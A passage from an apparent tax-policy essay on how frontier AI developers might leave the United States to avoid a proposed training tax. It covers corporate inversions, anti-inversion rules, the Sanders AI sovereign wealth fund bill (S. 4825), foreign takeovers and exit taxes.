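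At 70%, the new parent would still have been foreign, so the penalties for falling between 60% and 80% may have been enough to stop Pfizer. But they may not have been the only reason, because on the same day the Treasury proposed limits on using loans within a group to move profits out of the United States, which would also have made the merger less valuable.

The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, challenged the rule in court. In 2017, a federal judge in Texas struck down the temporary version because the Treasury had not asked for public comments first, but found that the Treasury had the authority to make such a rule. The final version took effect in July 2018. A training tax would need to give the tax authority similar power to write rules, because nobody drafting the law in 2004 could have anticipated a merger like Pfizer's.

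Some countries may not be able to copy these rules. Marples and Gravelle write that European freedom-of-movement law prevented Britain, then an EU member, from having anti-inversion laws. France could face the same obstacle if Mistral tried to move its parent company to Ireland.

### Excise taxes that use the same definitions

Congress wrote the anti-inversion definitions for the income tax but has already used them for two excise taxes, which is useful precedent for a tax on training. One of these, section 4985, applies when a company inverts with ownership continuity between 60% and 80%. It taxes stock options and similar awards held by the company's officers and directors in the six months before and after the inversion. Congress set the rate at 15% in 2004 and raised it to 20% in 2017. An executive with $200 million of such awards would now owe $40 million.

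The charge is meant to give the people who decide on an inversion a personal reason to oppose it, which works only if they bear the cost themselves. *Companies Fleeing Taxes Pay CEOs Extra as Law Backfires*, a 2014 Bloomberg article that Marples and Gravelle cite, reported that companies were reimbursing their chief executives for it. A training tax with a similar charge would need to deal with these reimbursements.

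Section 4501 is a closer model for a training tax. It normally taxes listed American companies 1% of the value of the stock they buy back from shareholders. If a company has inverted since September 2021 with ownership continuity between 60% and 80%, then for ten years its old American parent owes the tax on buybacks by its new foreign parent. If D inverted and its foreign parent then bought back $20 billion of stock, D would owe $200 million.

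Congress could write a training tax the same way, by charging the surviving American company for training by its foreign parent and the parent's other subsidiaries. Suppose D merged with a $100 billion partner and the combined group still spent $10 billion a year on training, all of it through foreign companies. At a 10% rate, D would owe $1 billion a year, as it did before the inversion. The new parent would stay foreign for other purposes, but the government would still have an American company to bill. If the charge lasted only ten years, as in section 4501, D could eventually escape it.

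### What ended the wave

No major tax-motivated inversion has taken place since the 2017 tax law, according to the Tax Policy Center. *A Competitive U.S. Tax System Supports Business Investment in America* (2025), a newsletter that defends the law, counts 27 inversions in the five years before it and none since, and credits the law's cut in the corporate tax rate from 35% to 21%. If that is right, companies stopped inverting because leaving no longer saved enough money, and a heavy tax on training could make them start again. If the anti-inversion rules stopped them instead, those rules might also keep AI developers from leaving.

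The timing suggests that the 2016 regulations, more than the later tax cut, reduced inversions. Irish companies' purchases of American businesses, a rough indicator of inversions, fell from $176 billion in 2015 to $35 billion in 2016 and $7 billion in 2017, before the lower tax rate took effect in 2018. Marples and Gravelle conclude that the regulations had already discouraged most tax-motivated inversions. But companies may also have been waiting for the tax cut. Pfizer's chief executive said in 2017 that deals were generally on hold while Congress considered tax reform.

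The number of completed inversions fell more slowly than the value of deals. CBO counts 60 from 1983 through 2015, peaking at seven in both 2012 and 2015, and at least six more followed in 2016. Of the ten companies that proposed inversions before the Treasury's notice in September 2014, four went ahead. Not all the others canceled because of the rules. Pfizer's earlier attempt to merge with the British company AstraZeneca failed because the two companies couldn't agree on terms, and the pharmacy chain Walgreens cited public and political pressure. Foreign companies then bought three of the six that canceled, so the United States lost their residence anyway.

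The 2017 law also makes it harder to separate the two explanations, because it added penalties when it cut the rate. Shareholders of newly inverted companies lost the lower tax rate on dividends, for example, and companies that inverted within ten years had to pay the old 35% rate on their past foreign profits. Some tax advisers doubted that the penalties would be enough. International Tax Review's *US companies seek inversions despite GILTI rules* quotes John Samuels of the investment firm Blackstone, who expected companies to sell their foreign operations in pieces small enough to avoid the 60% test.

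So far, that prediction looks wrong for large companies. Herzfeld (2026) writes in *Inverting the Tax Landscape* that the trend of the 2010s has reversed, and her subtitle, *Domestications*, refers to companies moving their legal home to the United States. Rules against leaving can't explain why companies would want to move in, so the lower tax burden must be part of the reason. Most plausibly, the Treasury's rules stopped the largest deals in 2016, and the tax cut then removed much of the incentive to find new ways to leave.

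A training tax would give developers a much stronger reason to leave than most inverted companies had. CBO estimates that 26 of the 52 companies that inverted from 1994 through 2014 saved an average of $45 million in worldwide tax in the first year, and none saved more than $237 million. D would save up to $1 billion a year. CBO's average leaves out the other 26 companies, mostly because many of them were losing money. An income tax gives unprofitable companies little immediate reason to leave, but a tax on training spending would apply to them from the start.

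Past inversions were also concentrated in industries where the parent's residence mattered most. Drug companies, insurers and oil-drilling businesses accounted for 23 of the 60 inversions. The United States taxed much of their foreign income immediately, while companies in most other industries could defer the tax for years. The parent's residence would matter even more for frontier AI developers under a residence-based training tax. But the nine drug companies that completed inversions held only about 3% of their industry's assets in 2011, so most of the drug industry stayed.

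### Which shareholders gain and which lose

One reason so few companies left is that their shareholders owe capital gains tax when they do. Desai and Hines call this tax a natural brake on inversions. They found that share prices rose by an average of 1.7% when companies announced an inversion, but the price does not include the personal tax that each shareholder will owe. Companies that inverted tended to have shareholders with smaller gains to tax, and their shares typically stood at 88% of their average price over the previous year.

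*Are corporate inversions good for shareholders?* (Babkin, Glover and Levine, 2017) uses a model to compare the corporate tax an inversion saves with the personal tax it costs shareholders. The 2016 draft applied the model to 60 inversions announced from 1993 to 2015. It estimated that shareholders who owed no American capital gains tax, such as those with retirement accounts, gained 4.9% on average, while taxable shareholders lost 1.9%. An older Californian who had planned to leave her shares to her heirs, who would have owed no tax on the past gain, lost 20.6%. These estimates depend on the model's assumptions about how long people would otherwise have held their shares.

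Babkin and colleagues estimate that the personal taxes offset 39% of the corporate tax revenue the government loses when a company reincorporates abroad.

For a developer whose shares have risen sharply, the personal tax could exceed the whole benefit of leaving. Suppose D's shareholders paid $60 billion for stock now worth $300 billion, and taxable Americans own half of it. An inversion would tax those Americans immediately on a gain of $120 billion, and at a 20% rate they would owe $24 billion. If they would otherwise have sold in ten years, the same tax would cost only $9.3 billion in today's money, at a 10% discount rate, so inverting would cost them $14.7 billion. Escaping the training tax would be worth at most $10 billion to D, and half of that would go to the taxable Americans. They would lose nearly $10 billion overall, while D's foreign and tax-exempt shareholders would gain $5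 billion.

Whether D inverts depends on its managers and on which of these shareholders has more influence. Babkin and colleagues found that chief executives usually gained from inversions, partly because the capital gains tax did not apply to their many stock options. Companies were more likely to invert when the chief executive stood to gain more and less likely when their shareholders faced larger personal taxes. AI developers have founders and early employees with enormous untaxed gains, who would have good reason to oppose a move, but also foreign investors who would owe no tax on it.

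These rules would deter D less if AI share prices collapsed. If D's value fell from $300 billion to $60 billion, its shareholders would have no overall gain left to tax, and a partner worth just over $15 billion would be enough to get below the 80% threshold. A training tax of $1 billion a year would also be a much heavier burden on a company of that size, so D would have more reason to leave just as the rules became weaker.

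## Would the rule against moving abroad in the 2026 Senate AI bill hold?

S. 4825, the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced on June 18, 2026, includes a 50% ownership test for AI companies. The test would make it much harder for a large American developer to leave by merging with a foreign company. But it would take effect on the same day as the tax it protects, and most of that tax is charged only once, so a developer that left early enough might never face the test. Companies would also have to pay the tax in their own stock, and American law may be unable to make a Bermuda company issue any. The same test would be more effective at protecting a yearly cash tax on training.

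### A tax paid in stock

Under the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a large AI company would issue enough new shares to give the Treasury half of its stock. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?*, which opposes the bill, explains that a company with 100 shares would have to create 100 new ones, halving each existing shareholder's stake. No cash would leave the company, but if D were worth $300 billion, its shareholders would lose $150 billion. Whenever D later issued stock, including to employees, it would have to give the Treasury an equal amount.

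The bill's purpose is public ownership. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sanders's Senate office, estimates that the fund holding the stock would be worth $7 trillion. Paying out 5% of that would cost $350 billion a year, a little over $1,000 for each American. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) asks where the money would come from if the fund can't sell its shares. The bill's text says only that payouts can't "require" a sale, which is slightly looser than a ban on selling, but dividends from young AI companies would not come close to 5%.

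Seven commissioners would vote the fund's shares and put representatives on each company's board. Sanders said Americans must be able to slow AI down, and half the votes would let the commission block any decision that needs a majority, but not pass one on its own. The tax itself would not slow training, because D would owe the same $150 billion whether it trained one model or ten the next year. It is therefore not a corrective tax in the usual sense.

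The text that Sanders's office published uses the same main numbers as PRIA's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, an online summary of the bill as introduced. Both include the 50% stake, the $200 million threshold, the same penalties and a start date 90 days after enactment.

### Which companies would owe it

A company would owe the tax if it took in more than $200 million in a year from AI data centers, AI computing infrastructure, AI services or advanced robotics. "AI services" means developing, distributing or selling a model trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a threshold the Treasury would adjust each year as training methods improve. The training compute of the trillion-parameter model described at the start, 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, is twelve times that threshold. But a laboratory that trained such a model and sold nothing would not owe the tax, however dangerous the model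 was, while Nvidia would owe half its stock because it sells chips.

Related companies have to add their receipts together, so if D had two subsidiaries with $150 million of AI sales each, both would be over the threshold. The bill does not combine their tax, however. Read literally, it would make an AI parent and its AI subsidiary each owe half their stock. The Treasury would then own 50% of the subsidiary directly and another 25% through its half of the parent, or 75% in all.

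Companies would have 90 days to separate their AI business from any others. Afterwards the AI company could not own or finance another kind of business, share directors with one, or enter a joint venture with one. The joint-venture ban would end D's venture with the foreign investment fund, which majority-control rules do not prevent. R Street's *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* doubts that companies could carry out the separation, because they have built AI into nearly all their services. That objection is fair, although R Street also wrongly describes the tax as a levy on gross receipts, which only determine which companies owe it. The bill also has a drafting problem, because if Alphabet missed the deadline, the tax would fall on its "separated entity", which would not yet exist.

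These companies' larger business customers would report what they bought and from whom, to help the tax authority find the sellers. The summary from Sanders's office, also called *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, puts the reporting threshold at $25 million a year. The bill's text refers to an amount elsewhere in the tax code that rises with inflation and now exceeds $30 million. These reports would show a foreign developer's sales to American businesses, but not how much training it did. A training tax would need similar reports from the cloud companies that rent out the computers.

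Under the bill's penalties, D might risk less by refusing to file a return than by filing one with a mistake. A company that paid too little would owe enough extra stock to bring the government's stake to at least 60%, so a shortfall of a single share could cost D's shareholders another $30 billion. The bill would place this rule among penalties that, under current law, apply only to taxpayers who file a return. For a company that filed no return, it would replace the usual penalties with a flat $1 million, as Leddy notes in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*. D would still owe the tax in stock, and deliberately failing to file is a crime, but Congress would want to fix this mismatch before relying on the penalties.

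### The 50% and management tests

The bill would keep the existing 80% ownership rule and add two further tests for AI companies. A foreign company that acquired substantially all the property of an American AI company would count as American if either of these were true:

- Ownership continuity is more than 50%, by votes or value.
- The group's management is mainly in the United States, and at least 25% of its staff, pay, assets or income is there too. Any one of the four is enough.

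Suppose D is worth $300 billion, pays for a merger entirely in stock, and keeps at least a quarter of its staff in the United States.

| Value of D's foreign partner | Where the managers work | Ownership continuity | New parent under current law | New parent under S. 4825 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | United States | 75% | Foreign, with penalties | American |
| $250 billion | United States | 54.5% | Foreign | American |
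| $300 billion | United States | 50% | Foreign | American |
| $250 billion | Abroad | 54.5% | Foreign | American |
| $300 billion | Abroad | 50% | Foreign | Foreign |

Today D needs a partner worth more than $75 billion to become foreign. The bill would require a partner worth at least $300 billion, and D's management would actually have to leave the United States. A developer worth $1 trillion would need a partner worth at least $1 trillion. Under the bill, the existing rule against diluting the old owners through a related public offering would also apply to the 50% test.

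Under the management test, the Treasury would have to treat a group as American-run if "substantially all" of the executives and senior managers who make its day-to-day strategic, financial and operational decisions work in the United States, regardless of their titles. D could not escape this test by flying its directors to Bermuda, as it might if the test were based on where the board meets. Moving a third of its senior managers to London might work, because the other two thirds are arguably not "substantially all" of them. The Treasury could write broader rules to cover that case, but the bill does not require it to.

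Neither new test applies to a group with substantial business in the new parent's country. The bill uses the Treasury's January 2017 definition of substantial business, which requires at least 25% of the group's staff, pay, assets and income to be in that country. Foley and McGrew describe the underlying regulations in *Final anti-inversion regulations retain bright-line substantial business activities test*. The Treasury could raise the 25% threshold but not lower it. A developer that met the threshold in Britain could put its parent there and still run the group from San Francisco.

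Senator Carl Levin's Stop Corporate Inversions Act of 2014 applied both of these tests to companies in every industry. *Corporate Tax Dodging Prevention Act*, from Sanders's Senate office, describes an earlier bill of his under which the United States would keep taxing inverted companies whose majority ownership had not changed. Congress has never enacted a 50% test, so there is no record of how companies respond to one.

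### Moves that the text might miss

Gaps in the rule matter more under this bill than they would under a training tax because more money is at stake. Escaping the 10% training tax would save D at most $10 billion, while escaping this one would save it $150 billion. Half of either saving would go to D's taxable American shareholders, who would owe $14.7 billion in early capital gains tax if D inverted. That is more than their $5 billion share of the training-tax saving but far less than their $75 billion share under this bill. The Center Square reports that some policy analysts expect the bill to drive AI companies offshore, and on these figures D would want to leave.

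The most serious gap is that Sanders's text sets no cutoff date for the deals its new tests cover. The tests and the tax would both take effect 90 days after enactment. By contrast, Levin's bill covered deals completed after May 8, 2014, shortly before he introduced it, and section 7874 was also retroactive. If D completed a merger on day 60, its lawyers would argue that the tests were not yet in effect. The Treasury could answer that, from day 90, the tests cover any foreign company that fits the description, whenever it acquired D. The wording supports either view, and a court might take years to decide.

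Ninety days is too short to arrange a merger from scratch. Pfizer and Allergan had not completed theirs after more than four months. But D could start negotiating as soon as the bill looked likely to pass, and until day 90 a partner worth just over $75 billion might be large enough.

After day 90, D would have much less to gain by leaving, because the Treasury would already hold half of its stock. D could escape only the tax on shares it issued later. The commission could also block any merger that needed a majority of D's votes, which is stronger protection than the tests. So for existing developers, the tests would be most useful in the period before they apply. The same tests would matter far more under a training tax, which comes due every year, because a developer that stayed for the first payment would still have reason to leave before the next.

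Young companies could also avoid the new tests by moving abroad before they owe the tax, because the tests cover only acquisitions of companies that already owe it, meaning those with more than $200 million of AI receipts. For example, a start-up worth $5 billion with $150 million of receipts would face only the old 80% rule. It could become foreign by merging with a company worth just over $1.25 billion, and then grow. A training tax with a similar threshold should base it on training instead of sales, since developers often spend billions before they sell much. It should also apply the tests to any company that crosses the threshold within several years of moving.

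A developer could also move abroad in pieces, because the tests apply only when a foreign company acquires "substantially all" of the American company's property. D could sell the weights of its best model to a Bermuda company with many of the same investors, and its researchers could resign and take jobs there. Researchers aren't property, and one set of weights, however valuable, may not be substantially all of what D owns. D would owe income tax on the sale, but its past losses might cover that. For partnerships, buying substantially all of a single line of business is enough to trigger the tests. Extending this rule to corporations would cover the sale of D's whole training operation, but not the sale of one model.

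The bill's wording might make all these moves pointless. The tax applies to "any corporation" with enough AI receipts, and in the tax code that term ordinarily includes foreign companies. The text also doesn't require the receipts to come from the United States. Under a literal reading, Alibaba would owe the Treasury half its stock, and so would D's new parent, whether or not it counted as American.

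A court would probably read the tax as covering only American companies. American courts presume that a federal law applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly says otherwise, and the bill would not need a rule against moving abroad if the tax already covered every company in the world. The summary from Sanders's office also describes the targets as the largest AI companies "in America". D's new parent would therefore probably escape the tax if it passed the tests.

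Even then, the old D would remain a Delaware corporation. If it kept enough AI business, it would owe the Treasury half of its own stock, leaving the foreign parent with the other half. D's owners would save only on what the group held outside D, so they would want the foreign parent to own the next model and sign the next contracts. A yearly training tax would have the same weakness unless it came with a charge on the old company like the one for share buybacks.

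### Can a tax law make a foreign company issue shares?

Suppose D merges with a $100 billion company under a new Bermuda parent, and the 50% test makes that parent American for federal tax. The parent is still a Bermuda company in every other way, so Bermuda law governs who can issue its shares, how many they can issue and who counts as a shareholder.

Sanders's bill would require a company to issue the stock regardless of its charter and bylaws. That would be enough for a Delaware company, because a valid federal law also overrides state law, but Congress can't override Bermuda's company law. If a Bermuda company's directors refused to issue the stock, or a Bermuda court held that they had no power to give away half the company, the Treasury might receive nothing it could vote or sell.

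The United States would still have some leverage. An American court could order directors who live in San Francisco to comply, and could fine the parent until they did. The parent would also own D, which has buildings, bank accounts and customers in the United States. But under the bill, only newly issued stock can satisfy the tax, not cash. The obvious fix is to let the Treasury charge a company for the value of any stock it fails to deliver, $200 billion in this case, and collect the money from whatever the group owns in the United States. Few companies could pay that much, so the threat of the charge might be enough to make them issue the shares.

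A cash tax on training would avoid the problem, because once the parent counted as American, it would owe money, and the Treasury would not need Bermuda's law to create anything. The Treasury would still have to find assets to collect from.

### Whether Congress could impose the tax

Companies or their shareholders may also challenge the tax in American courts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026), which does not predict who would win.

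The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking private property without fair compensation. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026), written before Sanders released the text, argues that seizing half of a company's stock is plainly a taking even if it is called a tax, because otherwise the government could take over a house by calling the right to use it a tax paid in kind. It also cites *Loretto v. Teleprompter*, in which the Supreme Court found a taking when New York made a landlord accept a cable box on a roof.

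In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, Bearer-Friend and Polcz defend the bill, which follows a framework they had proposed. They rely on a 1929 case in which the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells, which the state used to restore its oyster beds. The case is good authority that a tax need not be paid in cash, but weaker support for a tax of this size and kind, because Maryland took only a tenth of the shells and gained no say in how the oyster packers ran their businesses. Sanders wants half of each company and gives control as a main reason for taking it. Giving the Treasury nonvoting stock would make the bill easier to defend but would defeat much of its purpose.

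The charge could also violate the constitutional rule that Congress must divide direct taxes among the states by population. Sanders's text labels it an excise on AI activity, which would avoid the rule, but a court might treat it as a tax on owning a company. Scholars disagree about wealth taxes in general. TaxProf Blog's *Wealth Taxes Under The Constitution* summarizes an article by David Schizer and Steven Calabresi, who conclude that a wealth tax is a direct tax. In *Drafting a Constitutional Wealth Tax*, Brooks and Gamage think careful drafting could keep the risk small, partly by including a fallback tax divided by population.

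Sanders has one helpful precedent. In 1916 Congress taxed corporations on the value of their capital stock, and the Supreme Court later treated the tax as an excise on doing business. The rate was 0.05%, a thousandth of what Sanders proposes. A 10% charge on training spending would be easier to defend because it would tax an activity, be paid in money, and leave the owners in control.

Other critics object to public ownership itself. American Action Forum warns that government representatives with identical instructions would sit on the boards of competing companies, and doubts that the bill's ban on coordinating them would work. Leddy quotes Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, who argues that the government can't regulate companies neutrally while owning part of them. Bearer-Friend and Polcz reply that public ownership is better than the likely alternative, private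 deals in which AI companies give the president stock in return for lighter regulation. This debate has little to do with whether companies could leave, and Congress could adopt the ownership and management tests without the equity tax.

The rule is unlikely to become law through S. 4825. The U.S. Senate's record lists Sanders as the only senator to introduce the bill, and it had little chance under Republican control, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). If Sanders introduces a new version in the next Congress, the easiest improvement would be to add a sentence applying the tests to every move completed after the day he announces that version.

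## Which routes abroad remain once reincorporation is blocked?

Anti-inversion rules stop a developer's existing owners from putting it under a Bermuda parent company. They don't stop a larger foreign company from buying the developer, founders from incorporating abroad, or staff from leaving to start a foreign company. A developer can also gradually pass its models and know-how to a foreign company. These routes all cost more or take longer than a simple inversion, and most companies that could have used them in the past stayed. But a heavy tax on training would give developers a stronger reason to leave than those companies had. The American government could probably stop a developer from taking its chips abroad, but would find it harder to prevent a change of legal residence.

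### Takeover by a foreign company

Suppose a foreign company buys D for $300 billion in cash. D's former shareholders would own none of the buyer afterwards, so the ownership tests wouldn't apply. The management test in S. 4825 would matter only if the combined group's senior managers worked mainly in the United States. As after an inversion, D would still owe tax on its own training, but the group could train its next model through another company.

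Escaping the training tax is worth up to $10 billion to D, so a buyer from a country without such a tax could outbid an American one by about that much. D's shareholders would probably get most of the benefit. Huizinga, Voget and Wagner found in *Who bears the burden of international taxation?* that when a cross-border takeover exposes the target's income to extra tax, the premium paid to its shareholders falls by the full amount of that tax. If escaping a tax raises the premium in the same way, D's shareholders would gain about 3% on a $300 billion sale. Takeover premiums are often 20% or more, so the tax alone would rarely cause a sale, but it could decide which of two bidders wins.

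Taxes also influence which of two merging companies becomes the parent. Huizinga and Voget (2009) found in *International taxation and the direction and volume of cross-border M&A's* that the parent is less likely to be in a country that adds heavy taxes of its own to those already paid abroad. In their simulation, ending US taxation of worldwide income raised the share of parents located in the United States after cross-border deals only modestly, from 53% to 58%.

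The study behind the 6% figure for headquarters moves is also mostly about takeovers, rather than companies moving their executives abroad. Voget (2011), in *Relocation of headquarters and international taxation*, compared 140 multinationals that moved their headquarters between 1997 and 2007 with 1,943 that did not. An earlier version, Voget's *Headquarter Relocations and International Taxation* (2009), counted a company as moving if a foreign company acquired its shares or assets, usually with a change in the ultimate owners.

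Some of these companies came from countries that taxed foreign profits and gave credit for foreign taxes. For them, a 10-percentage-point rise in the extra tax due at home increased the chance of a move by 2.2 percentage points, or more than a third. Voget found no such effect for companies from countries that exempted foreign profits, which suggests that the tax was the cause. Introducing CFC rules also led to more moves, but this effect is clear only after he controls for lasting differences between countries.

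These results are fairly reassuring for a taxing state, since about 92% of companies would stay even after the 10-point increase. High-technology companies were also less likely to move, perhaps because they need headquarters near people with rare skills. But Voget studied taxes on profits, and a 10% charge on training spending could exceed a young developer's entire profit.

Lawmakers could respond to takeovers by charging D for its new foreign parent's training, as Congress did with share buybacks. They would have to decide whether to count models that the buyer was already training before it bought D. Counting them would make the charge very heavy for a foreign AI company, but the group would have a reason to label every new model as the buyer's own if they were excluded.

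The government could also attach conditions to the sale. The president can block a foreign takeover that threatens national security, after a review by a committee of federal agencies. In 2025, Trump let the Japanese company Nippon Steel buy US Steel only after the government received a "golden share", which includes the power to veto moving US Steel's headquarters or legal home abroad. A similar agreement could require D's buyer to keep frontier training inside D.

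### The British departures of 2008

Britain tightened its CFC rules and had no anti-inversion law. Businesses had long threatened to leave over tax, but few did. The Irish Times' *Taxing times ahead for UK chancellor* names four that moved in 2005 and 2006, including Shell, and attributes all four moves to big changes in their businesses.

The government then proposed stricter rules that would have taxed much of the passive income of British companies' foreign subsidiaries as it arose. On April 15, 2008, the drug company Shire announced it was leaving for Ireland, which had no CFC rules. Voget writes that about a dozen companies followed that year and that the government quickly shelved the controversial parts of its plan.

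Shire kept its working headquarters in Britain. According to The CFO's *The great escape*, Shire created a holding company incorporated in Jersey, resident for tax in Ireland and listed in London, then swapped the new company's shares for the old ones. The new company had to be both incorporated and managed abroad to fall outside Britain's two residence tests. Tax Adviser, a professional magazine, says Shire chose to manage it from Ireland partly because Ireland was close enough to be convenient even if some directors still lived in Britain.

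The British tax authority warned that it would check whether senior decisions had really moved. According to ACCA's *Residence and domicile*, one of the authority's most senior officials said companies could face years of scrutiny. But a real move of the board required little. Ireland's Central Statistics Office describes head offices of this kind as having a small permanent staff and little or no real activity. The board meets in Ireland, but its members usually work elsewhere.

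Some of the companies later returned. The advertising group WPP had left for Dublin in 2008, and its chief executive, Martin Sorrell, put the savings at about £50 million (Daily Research News Online, *New Year, New WPP*, 2012). After a new government relaxed the CFC rules, WPP said returning would have no tax cost "at least for the life of this government" (The Global Treasurer, *WPP Confirms Planned Return to UK*, 2012). Its shareholders approved the move with 99.75% of the vote (City AM, *WPP vote seals homecoming after tax cuts*).

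The media company UBM also returned in 2012. City AM's *UBM flies back to UK after near unanimous vote* notes that Britain was cutting its corporate tax rate to 22%, still well above Ireland's 12.5%. The treatment of foreign income therefore seems to have mattered more to these companies than the headline rate. Shire gave the same reason for leaving, and City AM's *UK groups hold firm in Ireland* quotes its spokesperson saying that no return was under discussion.

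Attributing foreign training to a parent would give developers much the same reason to leave, and D's $1 billion a year is roughly ten times what WPP expected to save. A management test that looks only at the board would not keep them resident for long. But the British companies kept most of their staff in Britain, so a direction rule might work better. If a developer's board met in Dublin but its researchers in London still chose the training runs, Britain could tax it on the basis of those choices.

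### Incorporating abroad from the start

A start-up that incorporates abroad has no American parent to leave, so anti-inversion rules never apply to it. Historically, few American founders have done this. Allen and Morse (2013), in *Tax-Haven Incorporation for U.S.-Headquartered Firms*, identified 918 U.S.-headquartered multinationals that first sold shares to the American public between 1997 and 2010. Only 27 of these, or 3%, had incorporated in tax havens.

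Shaviro had wondered whether American companies were starting to leave, because more newly listed companies were incorporating in tax havens. In a 2011 blog post about Allen and Morse's work, he accepted that the increase came almost entirely from Chinese and Hong Kong start-ups.

A heavier tax could still drive American founders abroad, as Shaviro warned in the article on electivity. A start-up that planned to spend $500 million on training before earning anything would owe $50 million, so its founders would have to think about residence much sooner than they do under an income tax. The sample also leaves out start-ups that never listed in the United States, including any that incorporated and listed abroad.

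If the founders set up a Cayman company but run it from San Francisco, a management test would treat it as American. S. 4825 applies that test only to foreign companies that acquire American ones, so Congress would have to extend it to every developer. If the founders live and work in London, the company really is foreign, and neither an incorporation test nor a management test would cover it.

The tax could still reach some foreign companies through owners who are American citizens. The CFC rules count citizens as American owners wherever they live, so a British company would be a CFC if three American founders each owned 20%. If it spent $1 billion a year on training and the law attributed that spending to its owners, each founder would personally owe $20 million a year and might have to sell shares to pay. Once the founders' combined stake fell to half or less, the company would no longer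 be a CFC unless other large American investors brought the total back above half.

### Staff who leave, and knowledge that follows them

Researchers can leave a developer much more easily than the developer can leave a country. California does not enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. Mistral's three founders came from Google DeepMind and Meta, and the company they started in Paris would fall outside any American tax based on corporate residence. They could bring their knowledge but not their employers' code or weights, and they had to find their own funding and computers.

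A law that discourages theft of trade secrets still can't tax people for having skills. China has gone further by restricting foreign travel for leading AI staff at private companies. In September 2026, it extended these limits to the spouses and children of people whose work it considers vital to state security, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). A democracy seems very unlikely to do this to protect a tax. It would be more realistic to accept that some researchers will leave and stop them from taking the developer's assets.

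Those assets are easy to copy. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which a ten-gigabit-per-second connection can send abroad in under half an hour. But sending the file to a subsidiary would not reduce D's tax, because the law could still attribute the subsidiary's training to D. To reduce the tax, D would have to send the file to a company it does not control, such as one that D's investors own directly.

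D could build up such a company over several years by licensing one model to it, lending it engineers, sending new recruits there and letting the American laboratory shrink. No single step would transfer "substantially all" of D's property, so an anti-inversion rule might never apply. D would have to run two laboratories for a while and pay tax on whatever it sold or licensed, but it would avoid the sudden, public change that a merger brings.

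Congress could respond by adding together all transfers between the same companies over, say, five years. It could also treat two developers as one group if the same people own more than half of both, so that the foreign company's training counts as the group's. The second rule would not cover a company with mostly new investors, but D's owners would then be giving away much of the benefit.

### What an exit tax charges

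An *exit tax* treats a company or owner that leaves as if it had sold its property, and taxes the increase in value. It is meant to tax gains that arose while the state still had the right to tax them. Because it does not tax future training, it would deter a developer from leaving only if the developer had large gains.

The EU now requires its members to have an exit tax. Voget wrote in 2009 that European law prevented Britain from discriminating against companies that moved to another member state. In the *National Grid Indus* case of 2011, the European Court of Justice ruled that a country could calculate a tax on a departing company's gains but could not insist on immediate payment. The Anti-Tax Avoidance Directive of 2016 built on that ruling, and its exit tax rules took effect in 2020.

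Under the directive, a company that moves assets beyond a country's power to tax owes tax on their market value minus their value for tax purposes. If it moves within the EU, it can pay in installments over five years. The country can charge interest and demand a guarantee if there is a real risk that the company won't pay. The remaining tax becomes due if the company sells the assets or moves them outside the area where deferral is available.

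Deferring an exit tax can change a developer's decision to leave. Suppose country A had such an exit tax at 21%. On the $50 billion of models and designs in the earlier inversion example, D would again owe $10.5 billion, slightly more than the $10 billion it could save by escaping the training tax. If D could pay in five equal yearly installments, with the first due at once and no interest, the exit tax would cost about $8.8 billion in today's money at a 10% discount rate. D would then gain by leaving, before legal and other costs.

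The exit tax also has a gap for a company that moves only on paper. The directive does not tax assets that stay connected to a branch in the country the company has left, because that country can still tax the branch's profits. But a training tax based only on residence would not cover the branch's training. D could become a foreign company, leave its researchers and computers in A, and owe little exit tax. A training tax would therefore need its own exit charge, perhaps equal to several years of D's past training tax.

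A Delaware corporation can't stop being American by moving its managers, so American law instead taxes certain transfers to foreign companies, under Section 367 of the tax code. In an inversion, this section taxes shareholders' capital gains if American shareholders together own more than half of the foreign company afterwards. If D gets around the inversion rules by merging with a larger foreign partner, its shareholders could also end up with less than half and generally avoid this tax, which makes other inversions unattractive.

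A separate part of section 367 covers intangible property, such as patents and software, that an American company transfers to a foreign one in exchange for stock. It treats the American company as if it received yearly payments tied to the income the property earns. In 2017, Congress expanded the definition to include a business's goodwill and its "workforce in place". That could help the government tax the transfer of a whole laboratory, though not the departure of researchers who resign.

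Founders can owe an exit tax of their own. The United States taxes wealthy citizens who give up their citizenship as if they had sold everything they own, on gains above an exempt amount. Moving to London doesn't trigger the tax, because the United States keeps taxing citizens who live abroad.

All exit taxes depend on valuations, and unlisted AI shares are difficult to value. If an investor pays $3 billion for 1% of D, the headline value is $300 billion. But the investor may have bought preferred shares, which carry extra rights such as being repaid first if the company fails. An employee's ordinary shares could be worth much less. The price may also be months old, and one new model can change an AI company's prospects.

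Weights are even harder to value because developers rarely sell them outright. Suppose D could repeat a training run for $1 billion, and expects the model to earn profits of $3 billion, $2 billion and $1 billion over the next three years and then become obsolete.

| Way of valuing the weights | Value | Exit tax at 21%, if D has deducted the training cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of repeating the training | $1 billion | $0.21 billion |
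| Future profits, discounted at 40% a year | $3.5 billion | $0.74 billion |
| Future profits, discounted at 20% a year | $4.5 billion | $0.94 billion |

If a rival released an equally good model for free, D's weights might be worth almost nothing. The American method of yearly payments avoids some of this guesswork, because the taxable amount depends on what the model later earns. But no valuation method applies to a model that doesn't exist yet, so D could leave its current models behind and train the next one abroad.

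### Could a frontier developer leave the United States?

The government might stop D from leaving even if tax law allowed it. To escape American control, a developer would have to take its chips, staff, money and models abroad, and the president could probably block this without new legislation.

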